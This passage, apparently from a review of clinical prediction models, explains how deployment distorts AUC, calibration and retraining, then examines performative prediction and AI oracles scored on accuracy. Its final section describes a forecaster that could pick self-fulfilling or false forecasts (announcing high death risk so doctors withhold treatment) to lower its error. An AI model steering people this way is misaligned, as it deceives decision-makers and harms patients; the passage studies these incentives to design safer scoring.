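- π₀(x) = 0, π_f(x) = 1 and p(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) < p(Y₀ = 1 | X = x): the group gains a treatment that hurts it.

For a bad outcome, the inequalities between the two risks are reversed. Accuracy on past data is not part of these conditions, so it can't guarantee a benefit.

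Someone who knows the past policy and the change in AUC can use the two propositions together to work out whether deployment did harm. The table lists van Amsterdam and colleagues' eight cases, with the reason for each.

| Who gets treatment now | Past policy | AUC after deployment | Deployment was | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients most likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Higher | Harmful | The group with the poorer outlook lost a treatment that helped |
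| Patients most likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Lower | Beneficial | The group with the poorer outlook lost a treatment that hurt |
| Patients most likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Higher | Beneficial | The group with the better outlook gained a treatment that helps |
| Patients most likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Lower | Harmful | The group with the better outlook gained a treatment that hurts |
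| Patients most likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Higher | Beneficial | The low-risk group lost a treatment that hurt |
| Patients most likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Lower | Harmful | The low-risk group lost a treatment that helped |
| Patients most likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Higher | Harmful | The high-risk group gained a treatment that hurts |
| Patients most likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Lower | Beneficial | The high-risk group gained a treatment that helps |

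The table applies only if the past policy was the same for everyone, the new policy treats one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. Outcomes must also not change for any other reason.

A change in the AUC shows only whether the treatment helps or hurts the group whose care changed. If we already know that the treatment helps both groups, the AUC gives no further information, because it will rise under a rule that favours patients with a good outlook and fall under a rule that favours those at high risk. Whether the hospital did harm then depends only on how it treated patients before it adopted the rule.

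For example, the two hospitals described earlier adopted the same model and gave a heart drug to patients with a predicted risk of 60%. Heart attacks became rarer in the hospital that had treated no one and more common in the hospital that had treated everyone, but the AUC fell in both, from 0.71 and 0.70 respectively to 0.62. Their records after deployment are identical, so no accuracy check on new patients could distinguish the hospital where heart attacks fell from the one where they rose.

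Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for looking back at a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation. They don't recommend it for new models, which they would rather evaluate in a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers can use the model.

### How large the rise can be

To see whether harm and a rising AUC occur together only in extreme cases, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for several thousand combinations of risks and treatment effects. In all of them, an untreated patient in the reference group had a 38% chance of the outcome. The other group's odds were between 1.1 and 2.5 times as high. Treatment could multiply or divide the odds by up to 2.5, and a further factor of the same size allowed it to work differently in the two groups. (Multiplying the odds by 2.5 turns a 38% chance into 60%.)

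Every combination agreed with the table. The researchers then left out the combinations in which treatment did more harm than good on average, because regulators would be unlikely to approve such a treatment. In some of the remaining combinations, deployment was harmful and the AUC still rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. These cases did not require the treatment to work much better in one group than in the other.

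The calculations show that such harm doesn't depend on bizarre assumptions, but they don't show how often it happens, because the researchers chose the range of values and nobody knows how often real hospitals resemble each combination. A rise of 0.1 in the AUC also requires a large effect. If losing radiotherapy reduced survival in the fast-growing group from 40% to 35%, rather than to 20%, five people would die because of the new policy and the AUC would rise from 0.60 to only 0.63. In a group of 200 patients, chance alone could easily produce a change of that size. A hospital would probably not notice the rise, and if it did, it would think the model had improved.

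### What calibration reveals

Hospitals can also check calibration, though van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers do this much less often than they check discrimination. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20% do after deployment. Its prediction for the slow-growing group is still correct.

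This is an instance of a general result, the paper's Theorem 10. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The proof takes three steps:

1. The model gives the two groups different predictions. If it is calibrated on the old records, each prediction must equal that group's old outcome rate.
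2. If the model is also calibrated after deployment, the same prediction must equal the group's new outcome rate. The old and new rates are therefore equal.
3. The difference between the two rates is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment:

p_f(Y = 1 | X = x) − p₀(Y = 1 | X = x) = (π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (p(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) − p(Y₀ = 1 | X = x))

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either π_f(x) = π₀(x) or the treatment has no effect on the group.

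A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for deciding on treatment if patients care about anything besides the predicted outcome, so van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is not. The medical centre wanted to give less radiotherapy because of the side effects. If radiotherapy had done nothing for fast-growing tumours either, withholding it would have left survival and calibration unchanged and spared 100 people the side effects, as the centre wanted. The theorem shows only that a model calibrated before and after deployment has not changed the outcome it predicts.

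The equation also shows why poor calibration is easy to misread. In the radiotherapy example, the group lost a treatment that raised its chance of survival by 20 percentage points, so the difference is (0 − 1) × 20 = −20 points. In the heart attack example, the group gained a drug that lowered its risk by 20 points, so the difference is (1 − 0) × (−20) = −20 points. Both models look equally wrong on a calibration plot because they predict 40% for a group in which the rate is 20%. But for every 100 patients, the difference represents 20 deaths in the radiotherapy example and 20 prevented heart attacks in the other.

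If nothing else has changed, the difference between the observed and predicted rates is exactly the effect of deployment on that group. Someone who remembers that the predicted outcome is survival, and that the centre has just stopped treating these patients, could recognise the 20-point shortfall as harm. But people usually check calibration to find out whether the model is wrong, so they would more likely conclude that it overestimated survival for fast-growing tumours and recalibrate it to 20%. That would make the decision to withhold radiotherapy look even more sensible.

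### Beyond two groups

Real models use many features, and few hospitals have treated everyone or no one. The paper's warning still holds, because one simple case in which a good AUC after deployment accompanies harm is enough to show that a good AUC doesn't prove safety. The claims in the table and Theorem 10 are stronger and depend more heavily on the assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave several extensions to future work: features with more than two values, policies that don't follow a threshold, and past policies that varied between patients or were partly random.

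The table doesn't directly apply to a hospital with a mixed past policy. Suppose two cancer centres each have 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Each centre used to give radiotherapy to a random half of each group, and now gives it to all the patients with slow-growing tumours and none of those with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy helps both groups at both centres, but by different amounts.

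| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours, untreated and treated | 50% and 70% | 40% and 80% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours, untreated and treated | 20% and 60% | 30% and 50% |
| Survivors before deployment | 100 | 100 |
| Survivors after deployment | 90 | 110 |
| AUC before deployment | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AUC after deployment | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the old policy, survival at both centres was 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones, so both would have built the same model. The AUC then rises by the same amount at each, although ten more patients die at one centre and ten fewer at the other. The table doesn't apply here because treatment has changed for both groups. This can also happen when doctors sometimes overrule a model, because they may change the treatment of some patients in both groups.

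A change in the mix of patients can also make a harmful deployment look beneficial. At the original medical centre, referring doctors might learn that patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy and stop sending most of them. If 180 of the next 200 patients have slow-growing tumours, the AUC will fall from 0.60 to 0.57. According to the table, a lower AUC in this situation means that deployment was beneficial. Yet only 4 of the 20 patients with fast-growing tumours survive, when 8 would have survived with radiotherapy.

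Calibration is less affected by this problem. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) considers models that predict a future outcome from its causes. He proves that if such a model is perfectly calibrated, a change in the mix of patients can alter its AUC but not its calibration. In the example, the model would still predict 40% survival for the fast-growing group, and the observed rate would still be 20%. Van Amsterdam therefore considers a changed AUC in a new setting unsurprising, but a marked change in calibration a possible reason for further research.

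The evidence from real models covers only half of this claim, the part about AUC. Van Amsterdam used 1,170 tests of 342 cardiovascular models on new patients. As his theory suggests, the change in AUC had a variance about eight times as high for models that predict future outcomes as for models that diagnose existing disease. But only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models, and the data contained no usable figures on calibration. Calibration may also change when patients differ in ways the model doesn't record. For example, if doctors still referred a few patients with fast-growing tumours, but only the frailest, survival in that group would fall for a reason unrelated to radiotherapy.

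Other changes in care may even hide the harm completely. Suppose a new cancer drug arrives just as the centre stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, and the drug raises their survival from 20% back to 40%. The model's calibration and AUC are then the same as before deployment. Someone applying Theorem 10 would have reason to think the new policy had made no difference, but more of these patients might have survived with both treatments.

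The "treatment effect" in Theorem 10 is an average over everyone in a group, so it can also hide harm when nothing else changes. In the heart attack example, suppose that the 100 patients with a 40% risk are of two kinds. The drug lowers the risk to 20% in 50 of them and raises it to 60% in the other 50. After deployment the group has 10 + 30 = 40 heart attacks, as it did before. Calibration is still perfect and the AUC is still 0.62, but the drug has prevented ten heart attacks in one half of the group and caused ten in the other. To discover this, the clinic would need to compare outcomes between different kinds of patients with the same predicted risk.

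## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it has influenced?

Prediction models go out of date as treatments improve and patients change, so developers retrain them on newer records. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should do this far more often. Their main example is EuroSCORE, whose predictions of death after heart surgery soon became outdated because surgical results were improving. Its successor appeared about 13 years after the original.

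Records made while a model is in use show what happened after doctors saw its predictions and acted on them. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) use the term "naive updating" for replacing the model with a new one fitted to such records as if nobody had acted on the old one's predictions. Naive updating does no damage if nobody acts on the predictions, for instance if surgeons use EuroSCORE's successor only to tell patients their outlook. If people do act on them, it can entrench a harmful treatment policy or undo a good one.

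### Entrenching a harmful policy

In the earlier radiotherapy example, a medical centre stopped treating patients with fast-growing tumours because a model gave them only a 40% chance of surviving six months. Suppose the centre offers radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%, and retrains the model on the first 200 patients it sees under this rule.

| Model in use | Predicted survival, slow-growing | Predicted survival, fast-growing | Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors per 200 patients |
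|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Everyone | 100 |
| Original | 60% | 40% | Slow-growing only | 80 |
| Retrained | 60% | 20% | Slow-growing only | 80 |

By the usual measures, the retrained model is at least as good as the original. It ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC on the new patients is also 0.71, and the 20-point calibration error is gone. It will stay calibrated when the centre uses it, because nobody's treatment will change. But out of every 200 patients, the centre still loses 20 whom radiotherapy would have saved. It can't detect this from its latest records, because they include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours for comparison.

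Retraining also makes the policy harder to reverse. If the centre later relaxed its rule and treated everyone with a predicted survival above 30%, patients with fast-growing tumours would receive radiotherapy again under the original model. Under the retrained model their predicted survival is 20%, so they would still not receive it.

Balcarcel and colleagues extend their ECMO example to retraining. The original model predicted a 9% chance of survival for transplant patients with severe lung failure. This was just below the hospital's cut-off, so the patients went without ECMO and died. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the hospital won't notice that these patients could now benefit.

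The example assumes that doctors always obey the rule. If a few gave ECMO to such patients anyway, the records would contain some evidence about how well it works for them. That evidence would probably be too favourable, since doctors would make exceptions for the patients who seemed strongest.

### Undoing a useful warning

A model that prevents harm can lose its effect when someone retrains it. In the earlier heart attack example, a clinic has 100 patients with a 40% risk and 100 with a 20% risk, and a drug halves the first group's risk. Suppose the clinic gives the drug to anyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, and retrains the model on each new batch of 200 similar patients.

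| Batch | Predicted risk, first group | Who gets the drug | Heart attacks, first group | All heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | – | No one | 40 of 100 | 60 |
| Original model | 40% | First group | 20 of 100 | 40 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No one | 40 of 100 | 60 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | First group | 20 of 100 | 40 |

Each model fits the previous batch perfectly but is wrong about the first group in the next batch. The clinic prevents 20 heart attacks in every other batch and none in the rest.

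The swing would probably be less abrupt in a real clinic, because doctors remember which kinds of patients worried them and developers often add new records to old ones instead of replacing them. But in this example, adding records only delays the mistake. If each batch of records is the same size, the first group's predicted risk falls from 40% to 30%, 27%, 25% and then 24%, when the clinic withdraws the drug.

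Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. An unvaccinated population has a high risk, so vaccination becomes widespread. Later the risk looks low, and someone who ignores the reason may conclude that vaccination is no longer needed.

In their second example, a certain drug raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. A model used to predict these admissions captures the effect accurately, and doctors take patients off the drug. The next model is trained on the prescriptions patients had when they were scored and on what happened to them afterwards. Many patients recorded as taking the drug had since stopped, so the new model underestimates the drug's danger.

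Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) had already described the general problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. The better a model and the treatments it prompts are at preventing an outcome, the sooner the model will seem to have deteriorated. They warned that refitting it may not be the best response. In a published reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) added that high-risk patients can be classed as low-risk because similar patients received treatment, as with QRISK3. They wrote that updating a model that has worked well makes this worse.

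### Predictions that settle and predictions that swing

The clinic's predictions swing between two values because its rule is all or nothing. Liley and colleagues analyse what happens when doctors respond by degrees. For one type of patient, let z be the risk announced to doctors and h(z) the risk those patients then face. A higher announced risk prompts more treatment, so h(z) falls as z rises. If the data are plentiful and the fit is perfect, each retraining replaces the announced risk with the risk that resulted from it:

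new prediction = h(old prediction)

The predictions can settle only at the one value z₀ for which h(z₀) = z₀. According to the paper's first theorem, whether they do depends on how strongly the true risk responds to the announced one. If the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, predictions that don't start at z₀ never settle and end up alternating between two values. The predictions do settle if a small change in the score changes treatment only a little, and a small change in treatment changes the true risk only a little.

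For example, suppose a patient's risk without treatment is 60%, and doctors lower it by half the predicted risk z. The actual risk is then h(z) = 60% − z/2. With each retraining, the prediction changes from 60% to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, overshooting by less each time, until it settles at 40%. If doctors instead lower the risk by the full predicted amount, h(z) = 60% − z, and the predictions alternate between 60% and 0% forever.

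Repeated retraining can settle without giving patients the best available care. Liley and colleagues define the goal as the fewest bad outcomes for a fixed amount of treatment, and they give an example in which retraining converges on something worse.

They also show that a better method of fitting models can appear worse. A new version of a model might predict more accurately than the old one if nobody intervened, but its measured accuracy can be lower because people are acting on predictions in the meantime. A hospital that compares the two measured accuracies may then keep the inferior model.

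The analysis makes the strong simplifying assumptions that every round brings new patients from an unchanging population and that developers use only the latest round of data. Real retraining is messier, so the exact oscillations are unlikely to appear in hospital records. But the model fits perfectly in every round, so a better fit alone would not solve the problem.

### Simulations with hospital data

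*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of these effects on patient data. It simulated what would happen to the performance of intensive care models once hospitals were using them. The simulation used 130,000 critical care admissions and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days, according to *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023).

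HealthDay (2023) lists three scenarios: retraining a model, introducing one model after another, and acting on the predictions of models in use at the same time. After retraining, the model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. With lower specificity, a model wrongly predicts death for more of the patients who survive. A fall from 90% to 80%, for example, would double these false alarms.

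A likely reason is that some very ill patients survive because of the warning. In the new records they count as survivors, although they looked just like the patients who died. The retrained model therefore learns a weaker link between severe illness and death. To catch as many deaths as before, the hospital has to flag more patients, and more of those flagged would have survived anyway.

The other two scenarios matter because a hospital may run many models. If a kidney model leads doctors to treat patients earlier, some who would otherwise have died may survive. A model built later to predict death would then learn from records altered by that earlier treatment, even though nobody had ever used the new model.

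The admissions were real but the effects of using the models were simulated, so the figures depend on assumptions about how doctors respond and how well their treatments work. They show that retraining can do substantial damage with realistic patient data, but they are not an estimate of how much damage it has done in any hospital.

Retraining can also increase false alarms in a way that doesn't depend on treatment working. Many medical records contain a clinician's diagnosis rather than an independently confirmed one. If a clinician accepts a false alarm and records the diagnosis, the error becomes a true case in the next model's training data. Adam, Chang and colleagues called this "error amplification" in the title of a 2022 paper.

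How much false alarms increase depends on how far clinicians trust the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that each new model repeats the false diagnoses in its records and adds false alarms for another 4% of healthy patients. If clinicians accept half of all false alarms, the false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 6%, then 7%, and levels off at 8%. If they accept nine in ten, it levels off at 40%. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in health care, advises developers to limit error amplification by carefully choosing the model's complexity and alarm threshold.

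### Stable and optimal models

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem "performative prediction". It covers every case in which deploying a model changes the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is an act rather than a description. Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself the apology. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory and surveys the work that followed.

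Let θ stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights in a logistic regression. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use and is written D(θ). Let Error(θ, D(θ′)) be the average error of model θ on the data that arise when model θ′ is in use.

- A stable model has the lowest error on the data that arise from its own use: θ_S = argmin over θ of Error(θ, D(θ_S)). Retraining it leaves it unchanged.
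- An optimal model has the lowest error when every candidate is judged on the data that would arise from that candidate's own use: θ_O = argmin over θ of Error(θ, D(θ)).

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable model if two conditions hold. The error must be a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the model's parameters, with a single lowest point, and a small change in the model must cause only a moderate change in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never reach a stable model, or there may be several stable models.

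A simple case shows how this works. One of Perdomo's examples is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that for one type of borrower

true risk = 10% + ½ × announced risk

The bank's records from before it announced any risks show a 10% default rate, so the first model predicts 10%. When the bank announces that prediction, the true risk rises to 15%. A retrained model then predicts 15%, and announcing that raises the true risk to 17.5%. The next round raises it to 18.75%, and further rounds bring it closer to 20%. An announced risk of 20% would be accurate, because 10% + ½ × 20% = 20%. Retraining converges because each change in the announced risk moves the true risk by only half as much. If the true risk moved by more than the announced risk did, the gap between them would widen at every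 step until everybody defaulted.

At 20% the model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but the borrowers default twice as often as they did before the bank had a model. Someone who checked its predictions against the bank's current records would find nothing wrong.

The optimal model in this example is very different from the stable one. Error is commonly measured as the average squared difference between the announced risk and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. If the bank announces a risk p, the error is 0.10 + 0.30p. The stable model, with p = 0.20, has an error of 0.16. The error is lowest when p = 0, so the optimal model predicts that nobody will default, although one in ten borrowers will. This forecast is badly calibrated, but it leads to half as many defaults as the stable model and makes them easier to predict. Ordinary retraining never reaches the optimal model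 because each round takes the latest data as given. A predictor might reach it if it could choose among forecasts by the error each would produce.

The borrowers are better off under the optimal model only by luck, because "optimal" refers to prediction error, not welfare. In the ECMO example, the retrained model predicts that no transplant patient will survive, doctors withhold ECMO, and every such patient dies. The model's error is then zero, the lowest possible, so it is both stable and optimal, even if ECMO could have saved half of those patients.

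A stable model may also preserve whatever a hospital did before. Suppose two cancer centres have the same mix of patients as in the radiotherapy example, and both give radiotherapy to anyone with a predicted survival above 30%. The first centre has always treated everybody, so its model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and it keeps treating them. The second has never treated fast-growing tumours, so its model predicts 20% survival for those patients, and it keeps refusing them treatment. Both models are calibrated, and retraining changes neither, but 100 of every 200 patients survive at the first centre and 80 at the second.

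Stability does have practical advantages. Liley and colleagues point out that people are more likely to trust a model whose predictions don't change erratically. Stability is also fairly easy to check, since a developer only has to retrain the model on the data that resulted from its use and see whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how the world would respond to every alternative. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore classify methods by how much developers must know about that response. They also note that the basic theory assumes the world responds only to the current model, regardless of which models came before. Hospitals hardly fit that assumption, though researchers have extended the theory to settings where earlier models still have an effect.

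Researchers also disagree about whether to counteract the influence of predictions or treat it as potentially useful, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025). The review cites Khosrowi's argument that neither approach is satisfactory, because the first may give up real benefits and the second may let developers' values shape forecasts until nobody has reason to believe them. For a model that guides treatment, it seems more sensible to ask first which treatment policy gives patients the best outcomes, and then how accurate the predictions are under that policy.

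### When the model decides what gets recorded

A model can distort future data by changing which outcomes are observed, as well as by changing the outcomes themselves. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a lender whose records cover only the loans it approved. If a model wrongly rates some group as a bad risk, the lender refuses them and never learns that they would have repaid. Similarly, a hospital that gave a diagnostic test only to patients flagged by a model would find the disease only in those patients.

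Police forces face this problem if they use recorded crime to decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. A model fitted to these records sends all the patrols to the first district. Officers record 20 more offences there and none in the second district, because no officer is there. The totals are now 31 and 10, so a retrained model sends the patrols to the same place, on what looks like much stronger evidence. Crimes reported by the public would slow this down, as would dividing patrols in proportion to predicted crime, but neither would necessarily correct the records.

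*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) states that others had noted such feedback loops in predictive policing, but that nobody had yet observed them in health care. The lack of observations is weak evidence that none existed, because a hospital cannot easily tell from its own records alone whether a disease was absent or nobody tested for it.

### Holdout groups

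The most direct remedy Liley and colleagues discuss is a holdout group. Nobody calculates the model's prediction for a randomly selected group of patients, so it can't influence their care. Developers then retrain the model on those patients alone. In the heart attack example, held-out patients in the first group would still have a 40% risk, and the retrained model would keep recommending the drug.

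However, held-out patients lose any benefit the model brings. Suppose the clinic wants its holdout group to include 200 heart attacks, the suggested minimum for drawing a calibration curve. Three in ten patients have a heart attack when nobody takes the drug, so the clinic must hold out about 670 people. Half of them belong to the first group, and about 67 of those will have a heart attack that the drug would have prevented.

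The best size for the held-out group depends on how many people the model serves. A group that is too small makes the new model imprecise, so everyone else gets worse advice, while a group that is too large makes the clinic give up benefits for little extra precision. A given precision requires roughly the same number of held-out patients in a small service as in a large one. In a clinic that sees 2,000 patients between retrainings, holding out 670 means holding out a third of them, which few ethics committees would be likely to accept. In a national service with a million patients, 670 is less than 0.1%.

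The ethical objection assumes that using the model benefits patients. At the radiotherapy centre, held-out patients with fast-growing tumours would get radiotherapy, as everyone did before the model, and 40% of them would survive, compared with 20% of those whose doctors used the model. Because patients are held out at random, the comparison works like a clinical trial and would reveal the harm that retraining on the other patients conceals. But doctors would have to treat the held-out patients as they did before the model. If using it has convinced them that radiotherapy is futile for fast-growing tumours, they may withhold it from these patients too.

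Retraining on a holdout group keeps a model's own influence out of its predictions, but it doesn't correct a bad rule for using them, so somebody also has to make the comparison. If the centre used its holdout group only for retraining, it would get the original model back, with a predicted survival of 40% for fast-growing tumours. With the threshold still at 50%, the centre would go on refusing those patients radiotherapy.

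### Modelling the treatments

Developers can instead try to account for the treatments that patients received. Lenert and colleagues recommended modelling the outcome and the interventions together. Sperrin and colleagues agreed with the aim but thought that adding treatments to the model was not enough, because doctors choose whom to treat partly according to risk. PREDICT's medication entry misleads for much the same reason. Sperrin and colleagues want developers to use methods designed for causal questions to estimate what would happen to a patient if nobody intervened, and then to compare this with what would happen under each treatment.

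To do that, developers must know who was treated and why. Vaid recommends that health systems record whose care a prediction has affected. Liley and colleagues add that developers may need several measurements of each patient between the prediction and the outcome. Without these measurements, it is hard to tell why an old model has become inaccurate. The model needs refitting if the disease or the population has changed, but refitting does damage if the model became inaccurate because doctors acted on its predictions.

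Liley and colleagues suggest a third option, which is to keep the score fixed and use each round of data to improve the rule for treatment. They also describe a way to add new scores to old ones instead of replacing them, though that part of their work was not peer reviewed. In the clinic, doctors would keep giving the drug according to the original model and use the new one to find patients whose risk remained high despite the drug. Doctors would never withdraw the drug merely because it had worked, but the number of treatments could keep growing regardless of cost.

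No statistical method can make up for a complete lack of comparable patients who received the treatment. If no patient with a fast-growing tumour has had radiotherapy since the model was deployed, the new records contain no information about how radiotherapy would affect such patients. The centre would have to use its old records, which may describe an outdated form of radiotherapy, or resume giving radiotherapy to some patients with fast-growing tumours.

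## Would a system rewarded for accuracy bring about what it predicts?

If a system chose its forecasts to minimise error, and accounted for how each forecast would change the outcome, it would favour outcomes that are easy to predict. Those outcomes may be bad for patients.

### Certainty scores well

Suppose doctors treat a certain type of patient only if the announced risk of death is below 50%, because they consider treatment futile above that. Of these patients, 30% die with treatment and 95% die without it.

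| Announced risk | What doctors do | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Treat | 30% | 0.30 × 0.70² + 0.70 × 0.30² = 0.21 |
| 95% | Withhold treatment | 95% | 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475 |

Either forecast is correct once announced. A system that picks the forecast with the lowest expected error announces 95%, and 65 more of every hundred patients die than if it had announced the other forecast.

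The reason lies in how squared error, also called the Brier score, is made up. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split it into two parts:

expected error = (announced risk − actual risk)² + actual risk × (1 − actual risk)

The first part is zero for both forecasts. The second depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is. It is largest, at 0.25, when the actual risk is 50%, and shrinks towards zero as either outcome becomes certain. The score therefore favours the forecast that makes the outcome more certain, whether that outcome is death or survival. If treatment lowered the risk to 3%, announcing 3% would have an expected error of 0.029, so the same system would announce 3% and the patients would be treated.

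### More than one forecast can be right

The hospital has two self-consistent forecasts, which stay correct after people react to them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call such forecasts "fixed points" in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They study fixed points because some researchers have proposed building oracles, very capable AI systems that only answer questions, in the hope that these would be safer than systems that pursue their own goals.

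One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI announces the risk p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true risk becomes

true risk = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Announcing 10%, 60% or 90% makes the last term zero, so each of these forecasts is correct. The formula doesn't include the risk the bank would have faced if the newspaper had printed no forecast, and a self-consistent forecast can be far from that risk.

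The expected squared errors of the three forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecast of a probable bank run scores as well as a forecast of a probable escape. The newspaper would get the lowest expected error, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which would raise the true risk to 94.6%. That announcement slightly overstates the risk, and it does the bank more harm than any of the three correct forecasts.

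Changing the way forecasts are scored helps only a little. A scoring rule, such as squared error, is "proper" if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score when forecasts can't affect outcomes. It is "strictly proper" if every other report has a worse expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that once forecasts do affect outcomes, every strictly proper rule can favour a false forecast over a correct one. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast short of complete certainty is almost never self-consistent (equal to the true probability once the forecast has had its effect).

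For yes-or-no outcomes, a proper scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as desired. But such a rule is impractical because it has to punish errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. It also favours either the lowest or the highest of the self-consistent forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be arbitrarily close to self-consistent.

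Repeated retraining removes the preference for one self-consistent forecast over another, because it treats the outcome as fixed while choosing each forecast. The forecast it settles on depends on where it starts. At the hospital, a system that starts at 30% stays there, and so does one that starts at 95%.

### A forecast for each option

A forecaster can avoid some of these difficulties by predicting what will happen under each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecast of many cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low, while a forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. Either forecast turns out wrong, but the forecaster can correctly predict that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

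This works only if the forecast affects the outcome through the decision alone. Suppose nurses watch a patient more closely after seeing a high predicted risk, whichever treatment the doctors choose. The risk under each treatment then depends on the forecast again, and there may be no correct forecast.

Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not get the best score, because only one of the options gets tested. Suppose the hospital's doctors ask for the risk with and without treatment and choose the option with the lower risk. If the system correctly answers 30% with treatment and 95% without, they treat the patient and the expected error is 0.21. If it answers 99% and 95%, they withhold treatment and the expected error is 0.0475. Nobody discovers that the 99% was false, because nobody receives the treatment. Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem in traffic forecasting, where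 a forecaster can wrongly predict a terrible jam on a route where traffic is hard to predict, so that every driver takes the other one.

They prove that no ordinary scoring rule, squared error included, makes correct forecasts score best for every way people might choose among the options. They then discuss several ways round the problem.

The first is to score the system by how well things turn out for the decision-maker. If the hospital's system scores a point for each survivor, it loses points when a false forecast stops treatment. But it would score the same whether it announced 60% and 80% or 30% and 95%, because doctors would treat the patient either way. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy about the chosen option, small enough never to outweigh the difference between a better and a worse decision. Whoever sets the bonus must know a minimum size for that difference.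 The score must also measure the right outcome, because a system scored on survival alone would steer doctors towards a treatment that slightly prolonged life but caused severe side effects.

Another solution is to estimate the second part of the error formula, which measures unpredictability, and subtract it from the score. This requires outcomes for at least two patients under every option that doctors use. The correct pair of forecasts and the false pair would then both score zero at the hospital, so the system would gain nothing by either stopping or allowing treatment. However, the score still wouldn't penalize the false 99% forecast.

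Randomising some decisions exposes a false forecast about the less popular option. Suppose doctors follow the forecasts for nine patients in ten, chosen at random, and do the opposite for the tenth, while the scoring gives the rarer decisions proportionately more weight. The system's expected score is then the sum of its expected squared errors on both options, whichever one the doctors favour. The correct pair of forecasts scores 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575. Announcing 99% for treated patients adds (0.99 − 0.30)², or about 0.48. But of every thousand patients, a hundred miss a treatment that would have saved 65 of them. Fewer would die if doctors did the opposite less often, but the score would then depend heavily on a handful of patients.

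### Forecasts that nobody acts on

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on oracles tried to remove the influence of forecasts altogether, for example by having the oracle predict a world it can't affect. A hospital could similarly hide the forecasts for a holdout group of patients from their doctors and score the system only on those forecasts. Announcing 95% would then improve the system's score only if 95% of such patients died when doctors saw no forecast.

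This removes the incentive to steer doctors, but the hospital still gets a forecast of the risk under current care. If doctors without a forecast treat no one, the system correctly predicts a 95% risk, and anyone who follows the 50% rule keeps withholding a treatment that works.

Hiding a forecast may not fully remove its influence. If forecasts for other patients determine who gets the last intensive care bed, they also affect the patient whose own forecast is hidden. The method also needs many similar cases, so it suits forecasts about hospital patients better than forecasts about a single bank.

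### Models fitted to fixed records

The argument applies only to a system that takes the effects of its forecasts into account. An ordinary medical prediction model doesn't, because its developers fit it to records of past patients, and no choice of weights can change whether those patients died. If all of them received treatment, the best-fitting prediction is a 30% risk of death. A prediction of 95% would fit the records badly, and the fitting doesn't account for the low error that prediction could achieve if it caused treatment to stop.

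This is a good answer to the claim that every accurate predictor has a motive to manipulate people, but it doesn't show that such models are safe to act on. The radiotherapy model had no incentive to cause harm, yet it did so because the medical centre used its correct predictions in a bad rule.

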